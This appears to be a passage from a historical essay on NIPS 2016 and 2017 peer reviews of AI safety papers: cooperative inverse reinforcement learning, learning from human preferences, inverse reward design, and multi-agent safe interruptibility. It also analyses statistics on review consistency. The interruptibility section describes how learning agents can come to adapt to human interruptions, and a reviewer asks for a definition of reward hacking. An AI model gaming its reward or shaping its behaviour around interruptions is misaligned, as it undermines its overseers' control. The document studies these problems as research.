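Reviewer 4 thought the proof of Theorem 1 was either wrong or unclear, and singled out the statement that the robot "can also simulate C". C is the imaginary coordinator, which gives the robot an action and the human a rule to apply to her own preferences. The reviewer saw a contradiction, apparently because the robot cannot do the human's part.

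In the paper's proof, the robot sees everything that the coordinator sees, so it can repeat the coordinator's calculation. It then carries out its own part of the coordinator's instruction and leaves the human to apply her rule. The theorem therefore holds, but Reviewer 4's complaint about clarity was fair, because the proof covers this step in a single sentence. That sentence is still in the appendix to the online version of the final text.

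Reviewer 4 also said, without giving a reason, that the proof of Theorem 3 was not mathematically sound. The theorem is only that in some games the human should not demonstrate like an expert, so one correct example proves it. The office-supply example in the online appendix is correct, although the proof omits the algebra for its last step as "straightforward".

Another of Reviewer 4's criticisms seems to rest on a misreading. *Demonstration by expert* is the assumption that the human acts as if no robot were learning from her. Reviewer 4 doubted that this would hold in practice, because the human's reward depends on how well the robot learns. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues make much the same argument. They use the assumption to describe standard IRL, and Theorem 3 shows what is wrong with it.

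In the example for that theorem, the human makes two items, while the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Reviewer 1 asked whether this difference could be the reason she should not demonstrate like an expert.

If the robot had the same three options as the human, her best demonstration would be the one an expert would choose, which earns her the most on her own turn. If the robot saw her make two staples, it would infer that she preferred staples and make two more. Her total reward would be $4(1-\theta)$ for demonstrating with staples, $4\theta$ for paperclips, and 2 for one of each, exactly twice what each choice earns on her own turn. In the published example, the robot makes 100 items if it mixes the two kinds but only 90 if it specialises, so when her preferences are nearly balanced, she gains by steering it towards a mixture.

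Instructive demonstrations can do better than expert ones even when the human and the robot have the same abilities. They did in the paper's grid experiment, where both have the same moves. The robot starts its own turn from a random cell, so it can't just copy the path it was shown, and it benefits from knowing about more of the map.

### Nash equilibrium and the shared prior

Reviewers 2 and 3 both questioned the paper's use of the term "Nash equilibrium", for different reasons. Reviewer 2 thought it an odd choice for a cooperative framework because it comes from the theory of non-cooperative games. This objection is mainly about terminology. In game theory, "non-cooperative" means that the players cannot make binding agreements, and Nash equilibrium still applies when they share a payoff.

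Reviewer 3 pointed out that a game can have several Nash equilibria with different values, and asked why Nash equilibrium was the right way to define a solution. Suppose two players each earn 10 if both go to the front door, 1 if both go to the back door, and nothing if they go to different doors. Both going to the back door is a Nash equilibrium, because neither player gains by switching alone. But nobody designing a helpful robot would regard such a poor outcome as a solution.

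Reviewer 2 also found it strange that both players know the probability distribution from which chance draws the human's preferences. Since the human already knows what she wants, the reviewer asked why the distribution was not treated as the robot's initial belief. Such a belief may be wrong, which makes this one of the few comments that bear on the original safety concern, though Reviewer 2 did not raise it for that reason. The final version keeps the assumption that both players know the distribution.

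### Objections to the experiments

Reviewer 1 mainly complained that the paper had no experiment with real data, which made it hard to believe that the model would work in practice. The human in the grid experiment was an algorithm, so the results could not show how people teach robots. This objection would also have taken the most work to answer, because it required either human participants or records of their behaviour.

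Reviewer 2 asked whether the results might depend on the robot seeing only one demonstration. In the experiment, every demonstration starts in the middle of the map, and an expert goes straight to the best cell and stays there. If the robot had also seen experts start elsewhere, it might have learned about the second area of high reward from one who began beside it. Some of the advantage of instructive demonstrations may therefore come from having to fit everything into one path. The final version still uses only one demonstration, and its method for generating instructive demonstrations is designed to make a single path convey what many would show on average. The improvement might have been smaller with more demonstrations, but Theorem 3 does not depend on the experiment.

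The reviewers also had some trouble following the examples. Reviewer 3 could not tell what was happening in the grid experiment and asked whether the human was trying to navigate while the robot tried to help. Reviewer 1 referred to a "coffee supplier" example, probably confusing the office supplies with the paper's discussion of teaching a robot to make coffee.

### From the June version to the proceedings

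NIPS (2016) announced that papers were due by 20 May, that authors could reply to reviews from 17 to 22 July, and that final versions were due by 27 October. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues put a version online on 9 June, before they could have seen the reviews. It can stand in for the version the reviewers read, but the two may differ because there were nearly three weeks after the submission deadline in which to revise it.

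The reviews provide a second point of comparison, because they quote phrases and symbols from the submission itself. The table compares the comments with the final version by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues:

| Comment | Reviewer | Final version |
|---|---|---|
| Say more about King Midas | 3 | Adds a sentence explaining the myth |
| Reconsider "Nash equilibrium" | 2, 3 | Uses "optimal policy pair" |
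| Explain a symbol in Corollary 1 | 1, 4 | States the corollary in words; the appendix keeps the symbol |
| Define the notation for a best response | 2 | Defines it |
| Discuss what happens if several solutions are optimal | 3 | Mentions coordination problems but leaves them to future work |
| Define the coordinator's problem formally | 2 | Describes it in words in the main text |
| Give an example of the game earlier | 3 | Still introduces the office supplies after Theorem 1 |
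| Test the model on real data | 1 | Reports only simulations |
| Stop using H for both the human and the time limit | 3 | Still uses H for both |

Replacing "Nash equilibrium" with "optimal policy pair" improves the mathematics as well as the wording. In the two-door example, only meeting at the front door is optimal. The new term therefore answers Reviewer 3's objection about equilibria with different values, although the word "equilibrium" still appears on its own in a few places. The change does not help when two solutions are equally good, because the players might still choose different ones.

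The added explanation of King Midas is the change that most closely follows a single comment. Reviewer 3 asked for an explanation, and the final version says that the main character of the myth learns that his wish "leads to disaster". The review probably prompted this, but a colleague who read the June version could have made the same suggestion.

Other parts of the final version suggest that the authors did not work through the reviews line by line. Reviewer 2 listed small corrections with line numbers, but at least four of the errors are still in the published paper: "it get no more observations", "an POMDP", a sentence that begins "The robot reward function the robot infers", and a reference to "Kersting, Kand Shavlik".

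Reviewer 2 also suggested correcting the definition of the players' histories, which should begin with the starting state, but the authors did not make the change. In the published formula, a history begins with the players' first actions, so, taken literally, the players' policies cannot depend on where the game starts. The error is harmless because the surrounding text makes clear that policies can depend on the starting state.

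No reviewer specifically asked for the largest changes to the experiments. The final version replaces the June version's table of average results with a figure and statistical tests, and adds an experiment on $\lambda$, the number that sets how close to optimal the robot expects the human's behaviour to be. The $\lambda$ experiment is somewhat relevant to Reviewer 4's doubts about expert demonstrations, and the statistics may have been a general response to complaints that the experiments were unconvincing. But the authors may just as well have planned both before they saw the reviews.

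The published experiment reads like a study of human behaviour, with a hypothesis, manipulated variables and dependent measures. Its three measures did not agree closely (Cronbach's alpha, a measure of consistency usually between 0 and 1, was 0.47), so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues analysed each one separately. This analysis is more careful, but it does not answer Reviewer 1, who wanted evidence from outside the simulation.

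### The safety motive after review

The final version states the safety concern a little more strongly than the June version. Its opening now describes Wiener's warning as an early explanation of what can go wrong when "a powerful autonomous system operates with an incorrect objective". None of the reviewers had asked for this change, although Reviewer 3 had wanted a better explanation of why the model was important. The new wording also helps readers who don't know the term "value alignment", because it describes the problem before naming it.

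The authors may have felt freer to stress the concern once NIPS had accepted the paper, but a few words are too little evidence of this. The reviewers probably did not see the paper's thanks to the Future of Life Institute, because NIPS had told authors to leave acknowledgements out of their submissions.

Nothing in the reviews or the revisions suggests that peer review made the authors tone down how they described their motive. The contrast with Russell's earlier talk of "species-ending problems" might suggest that they wrote more cautiously to satisfy reviewers. If so, they must have done it before submitting the paper in May, and no public draft from before then is known.

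## What the NIPS 2017 reviewers said about learning from preferences and two related papers

NIPS published three anonymous reviews of the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues, again without scores or a meta-review. The reviewers did not mention safety or long-term risk, like those of the cooperative game paper a year earlier. They treated the paper as reinforcement learning research and disagreed about how much it added.

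### Important, trivial or incremental

Reviewer 1 wanted NIPS to accept the paper "because it is an important problem", and also liked the approach and the experiments. The reviewer took the problem to be how to train an agent when the reward function is unclear, and did not connect it to misalignment, although Christiano and colleagues do. The reviewer noted the lack of theory and guarantees without objecting to it, and predicted that the paper would "get a lot of attention from the community".

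Reviewer 2 wrote only three sentences. The reviewer called the method a trivial extension of earlier work, said that extending it involved no major difficulties, and did not discuss the results or say whether NIPS should accept the paper.

Reviewer 3 found the paper interesting, clear and technically sound, but "rather incremental". The reviewer hesitated to accept it because the method was so similar to earlier work on learning from preferences, and was unenthusiastic about its contribution, which was to add neural networks and apply the method to simulated robots and Atari games.

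"Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" also describes its key contribution as scaling up human feedback, so Reviewers 2 and 3 had not misunderstood it. The disagreement was about whether making a known method work on much harder tasks deserved a place at NIPS, which no reviewer could settle by checking a proof or an experiment.

### Synthetic answers and the true reward

Reviewer 3 also doubted the result that 1,400 synthetic answers trained the simulated robots slightly better than the true reward did. These answers could not contain any information that the true reward lacks, so the reviewer expected robots trained on them to do strictly worse. The authors' explanation, that the learned reward was smoother, did not satisfy the reviewer.

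The objection is right about information, but an agent can learn faster from a less informative reward. Suppose a robot earns 1 point for going through a door three steps away, and at first moves forwards or backwards at random. It has a one in eight chance of going straight through, and until it reaches the door it learns nothing from the true reward. The clips in which it scores usually also show it approaching the door. Since the reward model learns only which clip won, it may partly credit the approach. The robot then gets useful feedback from its first step forwards, which it has an even chance of taking. Researchers call a reward that gives such early guidance "better shaped".

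Reviewer 1 similarly suspected that people judge clips by something closer to value (expected future reward) than to the reward earned so far. In the racing game Enduro, for example, a driver close behind another car has not scored yet but is well placed to overtake. This could explain why training on human answers sometimes worked better than training on the true reward, but it cannot explain the result that troubled Reviewer 3, because the program counted only the reward earned within each clip.

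The proceedings text gives the better-shaped reward as a possible explanation. It adds that the difference may come from subtle changes in the scale of rewards or from entropy regularization, a bonus for varied behaviour that keeps an agent exploring. The online version by Christiano and colleagues lacks this second sentence. The sentence looks like a response to Reviewer 3, but it is not clear which wording came first.

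The exploration bonus is the least interesting of these explanations, but it would undermine the comparison most. It was the only standard setting the researchers adjusted for the robots, because an agent whose reward keeps changing may explore too little. If the robots trained on the true reward had a different bonus, the two groups differed in more than their rewards. The paper presents all three explanations as possibilities and does not test them against each other.

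### A written reward as evidence

Two other NIPS 2017 papers started from safety problems that the earlier conference papers had set aside. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017), written by the cooperative game paper's four authors and Smitha Milli, took up the King Midas problem of a badly stated goal. It proposed that a robot should treat the reward function its designer wrote as evidence of what she wants, not as the definition of it.

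In their example, Alice writes a reward function for a robot that she expects to cross grass and dirt. She never thinks about lava, so her reward function does not penalize it. A function that did penalize lava would have produced the same behaviour on grass and dirt, so the robot should not conclude that Alice doesn't mind it driving through lava.

Formally, the true reward is a weighted sum of features, such as the amount of each terrain the robot crosses. The true weights are $w^*$, and Alice writes down $\tilde w$. Let $\tilde\phi$ be the average feature totals that a robot following $\tilde w$ would collect in the training environment $\tilde M$. The model assumes that Alice is more likely to write weights that lead to good behaviour there:

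$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\bigl(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\bigr)$$

The number $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. Bayes' rule then gives the robot a probability distribution over $w^*$. The training environment has no lava, so the lava total in $\tilde\phi$ is always 0 and the robot learns nothing about lava from her choice of weights.

The robot also needs to plan cautiously. If lava might be worth +10 or −10, its average worth is 0, and a robot that planned with the average would drive through it. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst of several plausible reward functions. In simulated grids, it reached lava less often than a robot that took the written reward literally. But the same caution would also make it avoid unfamiliar things that are valuable, such as a pot of gold.

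*Inverse Reward Design* (2017) received more favourable NIPS reviews than the preferences paper. Reviewer 1 recommended acceptance, called the formulation "quite elegant" and said the work "offers useful new perspectives on the value alignment problem". The reviewer mainly asked for a test in which a real person supplied the reward.

None of the cooperative game paper's reviewers had used the term, although it is much more prominent in that paper than in "Inverse Reward Design", which uses it only in its related work discussion and last line. The term may have become more familiar in a year, or this reviewer may already have known it.

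Reviewer 2 liked the idea but feared "substantial confusion here at the core idea of the whole paper". The objection concerned a normalizing constant, the number that makes a set of probabilities add up to 1. Bayes' rule needs one that covers all the possible true rewards, and the reviewer thought the authors had mistakenly used one that covered all the rewards Alice could have written. But the model needs both. The second constant turns the formula above into a probability, and because it varies with $w^*$, the robot cannot ignore it when comparing possible true rewards.

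After reading the authors' reply, Reviewer 2 added a note that they had clarified the section and that the score had changed "accordingly", presumably upward. This review is the only one of the nine from 2017 that records a change of mind.

Reviewer 3 thought the problem had "real-world relevance" but found the picture of reward hacking confusing. The reviewer asked for a clear definition of the term and suggested showing an agent that earned a high reward by cutting corners or driving over people. The picture had also puzzled Reviewer 2, and it is no longer in the online version. That version still contains the typo "the these new cells", which Reviewer 3 had corrected.

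### Interruptions among several agents

The other paper, *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, came from El Mahdi El Mhamdi and three colleagues at EPFL, a Swiss technical university. It extended Orseau and Armstrong's work on interrupting a single learning agent to groups of agents. In its example, Adam and Bob ride in self-driving cars on a narrow road, with Adam in front. Adam often takes over to brake, which slows both cars, but he is afraid to brake when Bob's car is close behind. Bob's car therefore learns to follow too closely. Adam can still brake at any time, but he may be too afraid to do so if it snows.

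Orseau and Armstrong's definition compares an agent with the best possible policy. When several agents are learning, the best policy for each depends on what the others do, and learning may never converge. El Mhamdi and colleagues therefore required only that interruptions not stop the agents from exploring or change how an agent updates its estimates after a given action in a given state.

Agents that see only their own actions can fail this test even with Q-learning, which is safely interruptible for a single agent. Suppose two agents each choose 0 or 1, and both earn a point if they match. The second agent prefers 1 but chooses at random 20% of the time, so when the first agent chooses 0, it has a 10% chance of earning a point. If an operator keeps telling the second agent to choose 1, and it obeys 90% of the time, that chance falls to 1%. Interrupting the second agent therefore changes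 the value the first agent learns for choosing 0.

El Mhamdi and colleagues proposed telling every agent when any of them has been interrupted, and having them all ignore that step. Deleting interrupted experience can cause bias, so they assumed that an interruption depends on the situation before the agents act, not on the result.

The reviewers of *Dynamic Safe Interruptibility for Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* all liked something about the idea. Reviewer 3 thought the example of self-driving cars clearly showed the need for such research, and wanted NIPS to publish the paper. Reviewer 1 also liked the example, but pointed out that cars of different brands might not share information about interruptions. Reviewer 2 called the work an interesting theoretical extension that covered only "a very limited setting". The paper assumed that agents keep their estimates in a table,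 left out on-policy methods and had no experiments.

Reviewer 1 asked whether the new definition implied the original one or the other way round. The reviewer also thought the authors had wrongly dropped a condition at one point in the proof that ignoring interrupted steps removes the bias. Even if the reviewer was right, the result holds under the paper's assumptions. At every remaining step, each agent was following its own policy, and the frequency of interruptions does not affect what that policy would choose in a given situation.

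The introduction to this paper begins with artificial general intelligence and the newspaper stories about Google's "big red button", and its conclusion begins with the remark that progress in AI "is raising a lot of concerns". The reviewers probably read these passages, since they also appear in a line-numbered draft that is apparently in the format for submissions, but none commented on them. The broader concern was much more prominent in EPFL's press release, *How can humans keep the upper hand on artificial intelligence* (2017).

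### The nine reviews compared

| Paper and reviewer | Praise | Main criticism | Safety motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preferences, 1 | Important problem, good experiments | Unclear how closely the learned reward matches the true one | Not mentioned |
| Preferences, 2 | None, but notes the harder tasks | Trivial extension | Not mentioned |
| Preferences, 3 | Interesting, clear, sound | Incremental; doubts the synthetic result | Not mentioned |
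| Reward design, 1 | Elegant, important problem | Only toy experiments | Names the "value alignment problem" |
| Reward design, 2 | Relevant topic, interesting idea | Confusing central section, later clarified | Mentions unintended consequences of reward functions |
| Reward design, 3 | Interesting, relevant to the real world | Confusing figure | Asks for a definition of reward hacking |
| Interruptibility, 1 | Well motivated, novel | Possible gap in a proof | Discusses safe interruptibility and the cars |
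| Interruptibility, 2 | Interesting theory | Very limited setting | Discusses safe interruptibility as a technical property |
| Interruptibility, 3 | Important problem, valuable example | Few guidelines for extending the theory | Says the cars show the need for the research |

The reviewers discussed safety mainly when it was part of the formal problem they had to judge. Any summary of the interruptibility paper had to mention interruptions, but a reviewer could easily describe learning from preferences without mentioning misalignment. No reviewer mentioned superintelligence or a threat to humanity.

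### Formal merit and importance

NIPS may have accepted these papers for their formal merit. This explanation fits "Inverse Reward Design" best, since Reviewer 1 admired its formulation and Reviewer 2 was persuaded once the mathematics made sense. It fits the preferences paper badly, because that paper has no theorems and its one clear supporter praised the problem and the experiments. The interruptibility paper's most enthusiastic reviewer admitted they were not an expert in the area.

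Technical soundness was probably necessary for a paper to get into NIPS, but it was not enough. Cortes and Lawrence, the programme chairs of NIPS 2014, looked up the 1,264 papers rejected that year (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). At least 427, about a third, later appeared in other venues, many of them leading ones.

Another explanation is that the reviewers thought the problems were important. One reviewer of each paper said so, in almost the same words. This suggests that a reviewer can find a formalized safety concern important without connecting it with long-term risk.

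But reviewers often disagree about importance. In 2014 NIPS asked them whether each paper might have a major impact, and had two separate committees review 166 of the papers. The committees' impact ratings had a correlation of only 0.27, compared with 0.55 for their overall scores, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. The impact question had only two answers, which may explain some of the difference. Still, different reviewers might well not have called any of these three problems important.

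Reviewers are also poor at predicting which accepted papers will matter. Cortes and Lawrence found no significant relationship between an accepted paper's overall score and its citations seven years later, and only a weak relationship between its impact rating and those citations. Reviewer 1 correctly predicted that the preferences paper would attract attention, while Reviewers 2 and 3 gave no sign of expecting it.

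### Chance

Cortes and Lawrence had set up the two committees in 2014 to measure how much a decision depended on who reviewed the paper. Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2023), in *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary*, reported a larger repeat of the experiment from 2021:

| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers reviewed twice | 166 | 882 |
| Committees disagreed on acceptance | 25.9% | 23.0% |
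| Disagreement expected from random decisions | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49% | 51% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The committees did better than chance, but a different committee would have rejected about half of the papers they accepted. An early estimate in Communications of the ACM was higher, at about 60%. Combining the 26% disagreement with the whole conference's 22% acceptance rate gives that figure, but the committees in the experiment accepted about 26% of their papers, which lowers it to about half. The 2014 sample was small, and Cortes and Lawrence put the true figure for that year between 38% and 62%.

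Much of the inconsistency comes from differences of opinion. After correcting for generous and harsh reviewers, Cortes and Lawrence found that about half of the variation in scores reflected views that a paper's other reviewers did not share. When Beygelzimer and colleagues asked committee members about the disagreements in 2021, 48% of the answers were that the paper was borderline and could have gone either way. In other cases, one committee had found a serious problem that the other had missed, such as an incorrect proof or very similar earlier work. In 2017, reviewers raised the first of these problems about the interruptibility paper and the second about the preferences paper, and another committee might have given them more weight.

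Both experiments still influence research on peer review. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (2026) cites them at the start of its case for redesigning conference review. *The Review Lottery* (2026), a study of another machine learning conference, used them to check its simulation of two committees. The simulation matched the 2021 result when each committee had three reviewers.

Neither experiment covered 2016 or 2017, but the results from before and after are so similar that chance probably played a comparable part in those years' decisions. If the three papers from 2017 were typical of accepted papers, and the decisions were independent, new committees would have accepted all three about one time in eight. Stronger papers would have had better odds. Judging by the comments alone, chance probably mattered most for the preferences paper, which had one supporter, one dismissive reviewer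 and one who hesitated.

The choice of which papers to highlight is even less reliable. In 2021 the two committees selected 29 and 25 papers for oral or spotlight presentations and agreed on only 3. NIPS gave *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) an oral presentation and the preferences paper by Christiano and colleagues a poster, but this is weak evidence that the conference preferred the paper with the more explicit safety motive.

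None of the 13 reviews, counting the four of the cooperative game paper, discusses long-term risk, but this is weak evidence too. If each reviewer had independently had a one-in-five chance of raising it, there would still be about a 5% chance of finding no mention in 13 reviews. If each had had a one-in-ten chance, the figure would be about 25%.

Reviews of accepted papers also cannot show how often reviewers objected to a safety motive. If researchers had submitted 20 papers with that motive in 2017 and reviewers had dismissed 17 as speculative, the public reviews of the other three could still look exactly like these.
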